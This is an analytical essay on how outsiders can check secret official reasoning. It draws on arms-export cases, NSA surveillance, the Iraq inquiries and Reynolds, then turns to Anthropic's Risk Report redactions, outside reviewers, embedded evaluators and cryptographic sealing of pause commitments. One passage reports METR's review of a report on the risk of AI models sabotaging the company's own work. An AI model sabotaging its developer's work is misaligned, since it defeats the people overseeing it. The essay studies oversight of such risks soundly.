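The campaigners won on appeal two years later. Etherton, Irwin and Singh (2019), in *Campaign Against Arms Trade v The Secretary of State for International Trade*, held that the government had acted irrationally because it had not tried to decide whether past strikes had broken the law. Britain had trained Saudi forces and accepted their assurances, but without deciding whether past strikes were lawful, it could not know whether the training or the assurances were working. The judges thought the United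 Nations and human rights groups could often establish what had happened in a strike, while the government's secret information could help explain why.

The most revealing evidence was a spreadsheet in which the Ministry of Defence listed alleged violations. It at first had a box for recording whether each strike had broken the law, but nobody filled it in, and officials later removed it. The judges inferred from the closed documents that early in 2016 officials had either decided to stop making such assessments or changed their position on them. The judges found no document that explained why.

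This is the strongest case for closed hearings, because the secret evidence helped the challengers. Courts presume that officials have acted properly unless someone shows otherwise. Ouseley concluded that the campaigners could not have overcome that presumption without the closed documents, and the barrister who had represented them thought so too.

The victory did not end the trade. According to the Court of Appeal's *Campaign Against the Arms Trade v Secretary of State for International Trade* (2019), a press summary of the ruling, the government had to reconsider but did not have to suspend existing licences immediately. Until July 2020, it issued no new licences for weapons that Saudi Arabia might use in Yemen. That month, the trade secretary, Liz Truss, announced that officials had reviewed the allegations, that any violations were "isolated incidents", and that licensing would resume.

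This time officials sorted the credible allegations against fixed-wing aircraft into possible violations, unlikely violations and cases they knew too little about to judge. They treated every possible violation as a real one and looked for a pattern. The campaigners sued again and lost. In *Campaign Against Arms Trade v SSIT*, Popplewell and Henshaw (2023) held that the government's conclusion was rational.

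Their public judgment shows how little a reader may learn from such a case. In it, the judges describe an airstrike on a bus in a crowded market, which reportedly killed about 43 people, and say the coalition's own investigators found that commanders had not followed their rules for protecting civilians. They then refer the reader to the closed judgment and conclude that the government's classification of the strike was not irrational, without saying what the classification was. For two later attacks, they give only the place and date in the section on individual incidents before doing the same. They said there were very few possible violations compared with the number of airstrikes, but did not publish the figure. The campaigners' lawyers had to argue that the violations formed a pattern, without knowing which incidents the government had counted.

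Outsiders did learn that the special advocate, who knew which incidents were involved, contested several other parts of the government's analysis but did not criticise its reasoning about patterns. Suppose a reader thought this reasoning was equally likely to be sound or faulty, and expected an advocate to leave sound reasoning unchallenged 70% of the time and faulty reasoning only 20% of the time. The advocate's silence should raise the reader's confidence that the reasoning was sound from 50% to about 78%. These numbers are invented, but they show how the public can use a hostile expert's reaction to assess evidence it can't see. The inference would be worthless if the government could choose an advocate who never objected.

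Even a reader who trusts the judges completely learns only that a reasonable minister could have reached the decision, because the judges did not ask whether it was right. They also gave great weight to officials' expertise in predicting how a friendly government would behave. *UK Arms Sales to Saudi Arabia* sets out CAAT's disagreement with the ruling, but CAAT followed its lawyers' advice not to appeal, according to its timeline of the case.

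### The telephone records

Courts act only when someone brings a case, and people can't easily challenge a policy they have never heard of. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), revealed that the agency was collecting records of most Americans' telephone calls, showing who had called whom, when and for how long. The government relied on Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let it demand business records relevant to an investigation, but had not told the public that it read the section so broadly. The programme failed Thompson's condition because people could not debate a power they didn't know the government had claimed.

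Judges on a special court that meets in secret had renewed the programme about every 90 days since 2006, but they had heard only from the government. The court had no equivalent of a special advocate.

Officials defended the programme by pointing to its results. Keith Alexander, the NSA's director, said that month that the agency's surveillance programmes had helped to prevent more than 50 terrorist events around the world. This figure, later given as 54, included cases from both the telephone records programme and a separate one aimed at foreigners' communications. In October, under questioning in the Senate, Alexander agreed that only 13 of the 54 had any connection with the United States. He could identify only one or perhaps two in which the telephone records had been decisive.

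The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board could check the government's success stories because its members had security clearances and received classified briefings on them. *Statement of David Medine* (Medine, 2014) described the board to Congress as an independent agency that tries to make sure counterterrorism respects privacy and civil liberties. In January 2014, the board reported that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the telephone records had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. In seven years, the records had arguably helped to identify one unknown suspect, a San Diego taxi driver who had sent money to a Somali militant group. He wasn't planning an attack, and the board thought the FBI might have found him anyway.

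This is a rare case of an independent body testing a secret claim about what would have happened otherwise. The board could do it only because officials had said which plots they meant, instead of claiming generally that surveillance keeps the country safe. Investigators could then go through the files and check whether the FBI already had the same information from another source.

The board recommended ending the programme. Free Government Information lists separate dissents by two of the board's five members, Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook. Brand argued that a programme may be worth having even if it has not yet stopped an attack. This is a reasonable point about rare disasters, but it differs from Alexander's claim that the programmes were already preventing attacks.

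The board could not enforce its recommendations. Common Dreams (2015) reported that a year later the board still listed its first recommendation as not implemented. The programme ended in November 2015, after an appeals court found it unlawful and Congress passed a law replacing it. The same law required the secret court to appoint outside lawyers to argue the other side in important cases.

An overseer is also easy to disable. The board had no full-time chairman until May 2013, a few days before the first leak, so it barely functioned for most of the time the programme ran. In January 2025 President Trump removed its three Democratic members, leaving it with one member and unable to issue new reports of this kind.

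### Two inquiries into Iraq

In September 2002 the British government published a dossier on Iraq's chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Prime Minister Tony Blair wrote in the foreword that the intelligence had established "beyond doubt" that Iraq was still producing chemical and biological weapons. He told Parliament that the intelligence was extensive, detailed and authoritative. British forces joined the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, but nobody found the weapons.

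Blair had told the public what he proposed and his general grounds for it, as Thompson would want, and had kept only the sources secret. People could debate the policy freely, but they were relying on a misleading summary. Somebody had to compare it with the secret assessments behind it to discover that it was misleading.

A committee led by Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service, compared the government's dossier on Iraq's weapons with the intelligence assessments behind it, and published extracts from both side by side in July 2004. In March 2002 the government's intelligence assessors had called their information on the weapons "sporadic and patchy". The dossier left out warnings of this kind. Butler found that its judgements went to the outer limits of the available intelligence, but not beyond them, and that readers could have thought the intelligence was fuller and firmer than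 it was. His committee did not blame any individual. It recommended that future chairmen of the assessors be people beyond ministers' influence, probably in their last job.

Sir John Chilcot's inquiry had a much wider remit, covering the period from the approach to war in 2001 until 2009, and took seven years. Its report of July 2016 concluded that Britain had joined the invasion before exhausting the peaceful options, and that ministers had presented the threat with a certainty the evidence did not justify. It also described how MI6, the foreign intelligence service, told Blair in September 2002 about an important new informant on Iraq's chemical weapons. By mid-February 2003 MI6 had concluded that he was lying, but it did not tell the prime minister's office. It formally withdrew his reports in July, four months after the invasion.

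Both panels could read secret papers that most members of Parliament had never seen. But the government chose their members and terms of reference, and neither could change a decision already carried out. Chilcot also needed permission to publish. His inquiry argued with officials for years over Blair's notes to President Bush, including one from July 2002 that began "I will be with you, whatever". It eventually published 29 of the notes with small deletions, nine years after Blair left office.

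An inquiry can still influence the next decision, because officials who expect one have a reason to record their doubts honestly. But this works only if they do write them down. Butler could show what the dossier had left out because the assessors had put their doubts on paper. The judges in the Saudi case had less evidence, because no document explained why officials had stopped asking whether airstrikes were lawful.

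### The widows and the accident report

In October 1948 an American B-29 bomber caught fire and crashed near Waycross, Georgia, while testing secret electronic equipment. Nine men died, including civilian engineers. Three of the widows sued the government and asked for the Air Force's accident report. The Air Force refused, saying that releasing it would seriously hamper national security, flying safety and the development of secret equipment.

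When the government refused to let the trial judge read the report in private, he ruled for the widows. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the Supreme Court reversed his decision 6–3. It held that the head of a department must formally claim the privilege after personally considering the matter, and that a court must decide whether the circumstances justify the claim. It added that a judge should not insist on seeing the evidence, even alone, if there is a reasonable danger that it would expose military secrets. The Court upheld the claim without reading the report. The widows then settled for less than the trial judge had awarded them.

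The Air Force declassified the report in the 1990s, and in 2000 the daughter of one of the engineers found it through the internet. It showed that the Air Force had failed to fit heat shields that its own orders required to reduce the risk of engine fires, and it did not describe the secret equipment. The report would have helped the widows prove negligence and embarrassed the people withholding it.

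The families asked the courts to reopen the case, arguing that the government had deceived them. A federal appeals court refused in 2005, accepting that officials in the early Cold War could honestly have feared that details of how a B-29 worked would help an enemy. The judges did not have to decide whether that fear was justified, and they would have struggled to do so half a century later.

*Reynolds* is still the leading American case on state secrets, although the government's claim of secrecy in it now looks weak. The judge could have settled the matter quickly by reading the report. Later courts have sometimes read disputed documents in private, but the ruling lets them uphold a claim of secrecy without reading them.

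Eventual disclosure works only if the papers survive and somebody releases them. In Britain, Ouseley examined a secure library of closed judgments at the Royal Courts of Justice and found that no judge, special advocate or government lawyer had ever used it. But he opposed publishing old closed judgments, even those that could no longer harm national security, partly because the losing parties might try to reopen their cases, as the families in *Reynolds* did. That would cause trouble for the courts, but without publication nobody who lost on secret evidence could ever discover that the evidence was wrong.

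### When overseers must keep the secret too

The political theorist Rahul Sagar doubts that arrangements like these are enough. In *Secrets and Leaks* (2013), he argues that judges usually defer to officials on national security, and that legislators have to do much of their oversight of secret work in secret. The public can't tell whether legislators are doing this well, so the overseers need oversight too.

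Senator Ron Wyden was in this position with the telephone records programme. As a member of the Senate Intelligence Committee, he knew about it and opposed it, but could not lawfully describe it. In May 2011 he told the Senate that Americans would be stunned and angry when they learned how their government had secretly interpreted the Patriot Act. Few people outside the government could have known what he meant until Snowden's leak two years later.

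Sagar concludes that leaks are an indispensable but dangerous check. Leakers break the law on their own judgement and may not know what harm the disclosure will do. Sagar would excuse them only if they have clear evidence of an abuse of authority, do not endanger public safety disproportionately, reveal no more than they need to and give their names. Snowden named himself within days, but people still disagree about whether he met the other conditions. He took a vast number of documents, many of them about spying on foreign countries.

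It matters that leakers give their names because, like ministers, they choose what to reveal. Officials often leak secrets anonymously to help their own side in an argument, and readers who don't know where a document came from can't judge what the source may have left out.

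## Confidential reasons inside AI companies

Much of what outsiders know about Anthropic's early intentions comes from people who spoke privately with its leaders. As with a leak, readers can't tell what these accounts leave out. One Anthropic employee has also written a list of when the company should stop but has not published it, and the company removes some of the evidence from its Risk Reports before releasing them.

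### What Moskovitz and Gwern heard

Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, talked to Dario Amodei and came away believing that Anthropic had made a "commitment to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, then described his own conversation with Amodei in late October 2022. Gwern had understood that Anthropic would train models at or beyond the frontier for safety research, but would wait for somebody else to go first and release only "second-best models", so that it kept up with the race without adding to it.

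If Anthropic made this promise, it bears directly on the case for the company's existence, because keeping it would have limited how much Anthropic sped up its rivals. Gwern noted that the first two versions of Claude fitted the policy, since Claude 2 was substantially weaker than GPT-4. But a company that couldn't yet build anything better would have released the same models. The first real test came in early 2024 with Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic advertised as ahead of its competitors.

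One Anthropic employee replied that colleagues had talked about thinking carefully before each release, but only as general thoughts about strategy. He had studied the company before joining and never had the impression that it would avoid advancing the state of the art. When asked directly, Anthropic said it had no policy against releasing models significantly beyond the state of the art, and that it believed Claude 3 had been noticeably beyond it.

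Moskovitz and Gwern reported what they understood, which may differ from what Amodei said. Gwern wrote more than a year after his conversation, and after Moskovitz's account had come out, so the two accounts are not fully independent. One critic of the company has also confused the accounts, presenting Gwern's comment as Moskovitz's although it refers to "Dustin" in the third person. Because "meaningfully" is vague, a speaker and a listener could honestly disagree about whether Claude 3 broke the promise.

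Other people had the same impression. Ruben Bloom, whom Mowshowitz quotes, says Anthropic employees told him in 2022 that he should worry less because the company was committed to not pushing the frontier. Another critic reports that Nishad Singh, an early investor and former executive of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, understood the same thing. Amodei said in an interview that Anthropic shouldn't be "racing ahead" or building far bigger models than other organisations. So there is good evidence that Anthropic's people gave this impression, but much weaker evidence that the company made a commitment. Even Oliver Habryka, a harsh critic of the broken promises in the RSP, concedes that the evidence is largely private and ambiguous to outsiders.

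Mowshowitz, who shared the impression, complains that Anthropic should have known people were relying on it to choose jobs and decide whether to support the company, and that he saw no sign of anyone correcting them. This complaint doesn't depend on Amodei's exact words. A short letter to investors would have prevented the dispute if it had named the tests on which a competitor had to be ahead before Anthropic would release a model. Everyone could then have seen in 2024 whether Claude 3 broke the promise.

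### Karnofsky's unpublished conditions

Holden Karnofsky says he has "a private document on what sorts of circumstances I think would call for" a pause by Anthropic alone, and that he may turn it into a public piece. He also thinks such a pause could be right for reasons other than its consequences.

The document can't constrain Anthropic, because it contains one employee's opinions, he can revise it whenever he likes, and nobody else can tell when one of his conditions has been met. Mowshowitz knew about it and still read Karnofsky as saying that Anthropic would release its models almost regardless of its safeguards, unless doing so was obviously a terrible idea. That reading is harsher than anything Karnofsky wrote, and he could answer it by publishing his conditions, if they are less extreme than Mowshowitz supposes.

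He may have good reasons not to publish the list. A rival that knew when Anthropic would stop could plan around it, and journalists might report one man's rough notes as company policy. But his main objection to commitments is that they can force a company to do the wrong thing when circumstances change, and that doesn't apply to a list that binds nobody. He could publish it, later depart from it and explain why, and readers would learn something about his judgement whether he followed it or not.

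One of Anthropic's critics has suggested that its employees do something similar by writing down in advance what evidence would make them leave. An employee could keep this note private and still use it years later to check whether her standards had slipped.

### Who can read a Risk Report

Redactions in a Risk Report are the most formal of these secrets, because the RSP has rules for them. Under version 3.4, Anthropic may remove material to obey the law or to protect its intellectual property, the public or people's privacy, and it may redact for other reasons too. It promises to disclose that each redaction exists and aims to justify it briefly, though often only in very general terms. Readers can therefore see that a passage is missing but can't tell whether it would have helped or hurt the company's case.

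| Who | What they see | When | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The whole report and the internal criticism of it | Before they decide | Approve the report and decide what happens to the models |
| At least 200 employees | The whole report | Once it is final | Raise concerns and report breaches of the policy |
| Other staff with regular clearance | A version with few redactions | No time stated | The same |
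| Board and LTBT | The report, the decision and the internal criticism | Soon after the decision | Approve or reject the report if marginal risk played a major role; the LTBT can also request an outside review |
| Outside reviewers | Everything except what the law or Anthropic's legal rights require it to withhold | Within a week of the board and the LTBT | Publish their assessment without the confidential details |
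| The public | The published version | On publication | Compare it with later events |

Anthropic relies partly on its employees to object if the public version is misleading. They can report possible breaches anonymously, and at least one recipient of these reports is an executive who doesn't answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer. In March 2026, Anthropic announced that employees could also make informal inquiries. But its promise to let staff raise safety concerns in public covers only non-disparagement clauses and doesn't mention their duty of confidentiality. An employee who thinks a missing paragraph is decisive might be free to say that she is worried but not why, much as Senator Wyden was with the telephone records.

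The policy requires an outside review only if two conditions hold. First, the report must cover a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed its threshold for automated AI research. Second, the public version must be so heavily redacted that a reader could not meaningfully judge the report's conclusions. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board and the LTBT can each decide that the second condition holds.

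The first condition is the weaker part of the rule because it depends on a judgement that Anthropic already finds difficult. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that ruling out an earlier and lower threshold for automated research required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Like Anthropic's promises to delay, the condition also covers only automated research, so the company could redact most of its evidence about biological weapons without having to involve a reviewer.

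Another route is through the LTBT, which can request a review of all or part of any Risk Report under a power added in version 3.2 in April 2026. That version also requires Anthropic to brief the LTBT regularly, which matters because trustees who know little about a model won't know when to ask for a review. These changes partly answer Williams and Freund's criticism that under version 3.0 Anthropic would "effectively be grading its own homework". But the LTBT can ask for a private review, and the public might then never learn what the reviewer found.

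Reviews also come late. Anthropic sends the report to reviewers up to a week after the board and the LTBT receive it, and asks for comments within another 30 days, so an objection could arrive 37 days after the board received the report. By then the chief executive has normally made the decision, and the models in the report are already in use. Anthropic says it will try to move towards finishing reviews before the board and the LTBT consider the report. The review rules apply only to Risk Reports, not to the separate analysis that Anthropic publishes when it releases a much more capable model between reports.

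Reviewers who receive the report may not reveal secrets such as a model's size, cost or design, but they can otherwise publish any criticism, including of how Anthropic treated them. They must also assess the redactions and say whether any of them matter to a disagreement. A reviewer could write, for example, that she thinks the risk of sabotage is higher than Anthropic claims and that part of her reason is in a passage the public cannot read. Readers would then know that the passage was important, though they would not learn her reason.

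Suitable reviewers are hard to find. Anthropic wants people who understand how tests of dangerous abilities can mislead, and who have no financial interest in the company and no relatives, partners or housemates who work there. Their income and reputation also shouldn't depend entirely on AI companies continuing to hire them. Karnofsky points out that many Anthropic employees belong to the same social circles as AI safety researchers, and could become major donors to the non-profit organisations best able to do the reviews. He thinks compulsory review should ideally begin at a lower threshold, and says one reason it doesn't is that the company lacked time to work out what that threshold should be.

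By February 2026, Anthropic had completed one partial trial of outside review, covering one of its four main categories of risk. METR, which could read passages withheld from the public, examined a 2025 report on the risk that the company's models would sabotage its work. It agreed that the risk was very low but disputed some of the reasoning. The trial showed that an outside organisation could read Anthropic's confidential material and criticise the company in public. But it was an easy case because the reviewers broadly agreed with the company. A better test would be a review that found the risk unacceptable shortly before an important release.

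### Evaluators on the inside and officials on the outside

A reviewer who receives a finished report can check the argument but has to take many of the facts on trust. If an executive approved a model because he expected a rival to release something similar, and left that reason out of the report, the reviewer might never know. Someone who worked at the company at the time might have heard him say it in a meeting or read it in a message.

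This is the main advantage of the embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026. Much of that advantage is lost if, as Mowshowitz reported, the evaluators have not had full employee-like access, because evaluators who see only the documents a company selects are little better off than reviewers who are given a report. The companies could make the arrangement easier to judge by letting evaluators publish a general description of each request the companies refused.

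Access also has to continue after the evaluators find a problem. METR and Redwood Research, for example, had to rely on OpenAI's own statement that it had fixed the weaknesses they found in its production safeguards. An evaluator who stayed at the company could also test the fixes.

The law gives officials some access to company information that doesn't depend on a company's goodwill. California's SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets and security details from the safety documents they must publish, but they must describe and justify each redaction as far as they safely can and keep the full text for five years. Large developers must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessments they have made of the catastrophic risk from using their models internally. Companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI agree to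 give the EU's AI Office an unredacted safety report on each of their most capable models when they release it. The AI Act also lets EU officials demand more information and evaluate models themselves.

Williams and Freund thought that Anthropic's Risk Reports contained broadly the same kind of information as the reports for California and the EU. If so, officials can read much of what the public can't. When one developer claims that another is only two months behind, an office that receives confidential reports from several developers may also be able to check the claim by comparing them, which no single company can do. The AI Office would be better at this for released models, and California for models still used only inside companies, though a summary of risks may not show how capable those models are. Neither law clearly gives officials the job of comparing the reports, and they would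 have to keep most of what they learned confidential.

### Sealing a reason and opening it later

A company that can't publish its reasons now could still let outsiders check them later. It could give a document to a third party, publish a cryptographic fingerprint of it, or promise to disclose it on a fixed date. Each method has a serious weakness when used alone, but they work better together.

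A program called a hash function creates the fingerprint by turning a document of any length into a short string, which is 64 characters long with the widely used SHA-256. The same document always produces the same string, but changing a single comma produces a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to write a second document with the same fingerprint, or to work out the text from the fingerprint alone. Karnofsky could therefore publish the fingerprint today, release his document in 2029, and show that he had not altered it in between.

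Outsiders might still guess the contents of a short document. Suppose they suspected that a company had sealed one standard sentence containing the name of a test, a score and a length of time. With 50 possible tests, 100 scores and 24 lengths of time, there would be 120,000 versions. An ordinary computer could fingerprint them all in about a second and find the one that matched the company's fingerprint. The company can prevent this by adding a long random number to the document before fingerprinting it.

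Publishing a fingerprint also doesn't oblige a company to reveal the document. A company that seals a promise to pause and then breaks it can avoid ever mentioning the promise again. It can also seal several documents and reveal only the most flattering. Three yes-or-no questions about the future have eight possible sets of answers, so a company that sealed all eight could later reveal the one that proved right. A third party solves both problems if it holds the only document on the subject and has to publish it on the agreed date. But the third party might lose the document, leak it or give in to pressure. The company could reduce these risks by encrypting the document and dividing the key between three organisations, so that any two of them together could open it.

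The delay should depend on what the secret is. Leads in AI have rarely lasted more than six months, so information about how close a rival was would lose most of its commercial value within a year. Instructions for getting around a safeguard against biological weapons might stay dangerous for much longer. If each redacted passage had its own fingerprint, a company could release the information about the rival and keep the instructions secret.

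Anthropic could start with its Risk Reports. If it published a cryptographic fingerprint of the full text alongside the redacted version, the 200 or more employees with the complete report could check that the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust had received the same text. If the full text came out ten years later, historians could check that nobody had changed it since.

### An example, and what it cannot prove

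Suppose an AI company seals a document on 1 March 2027. In it, the company commits to stop training more capable models for 90 days if its best model completes half the tasks in a named test of AI research, unless it expects a rival to match that model within three months. The company publishes the document's fingerprint and gives the document to a law firm, which must release it a year later.

In July the model completes 56% of the tasks. The company records an estimate that its nearest rival is two months behind, and continues training. The rival catches up five months later, in December.

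When the law firm releases the rule in March 2028, anyone can recompute the fingerprint and confirm that the company wrote the rule before it made the decision. If the company also releases its July score and estimate, outsiders can see that it followed the rule, because it expected the rival within three months. They can also see that the estimate was wrong, and that an accurate one would have required the company to stop.

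One bad forecast proves little, since the company may have been honestly mistaken, but a series of them would be stronger evidence. If its errors were independent and equally likely in either direction, the chance of it underestimating its lead five times in a row would be one in 32, or about 3%. Anyone who saw such a record would have good reason to suspect that the company's estimates were biased towards whatever let it continue.

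The seal can't show that the rule was sensible. A threshold of half the tasks may be far too high, and a 90-day pause may be too short to fix anything. A company could seal a promise to stop only after its model had caused a catastrophe, and the fingerprint would still match. While a rule stays secret, nobody outside the company can point out its flaws, and rivals can't offer to adopt it too. A company that has no good reason to hide its conditions should therefore publish them.

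The seal also can't show that the company reported the facts truthfully. Its executives may have believed in July that the rival was four months away and written down two. They may have run the test carelessly, or falsely reported a score of 48% so that the rule never applied. A fingerprint made that day would prove only that they had not changed the figures since. To catch a false figure, someone else has to check it independently. An evaluator inside the company could run the test herself, ask the staff who follow competitors for their own estimates, and seal her record on the same day. Anthropic has promised to keep central logs of all its critical AI development once its models reach the threshold for automated research, and an evaluator there could compare her record with those logs.
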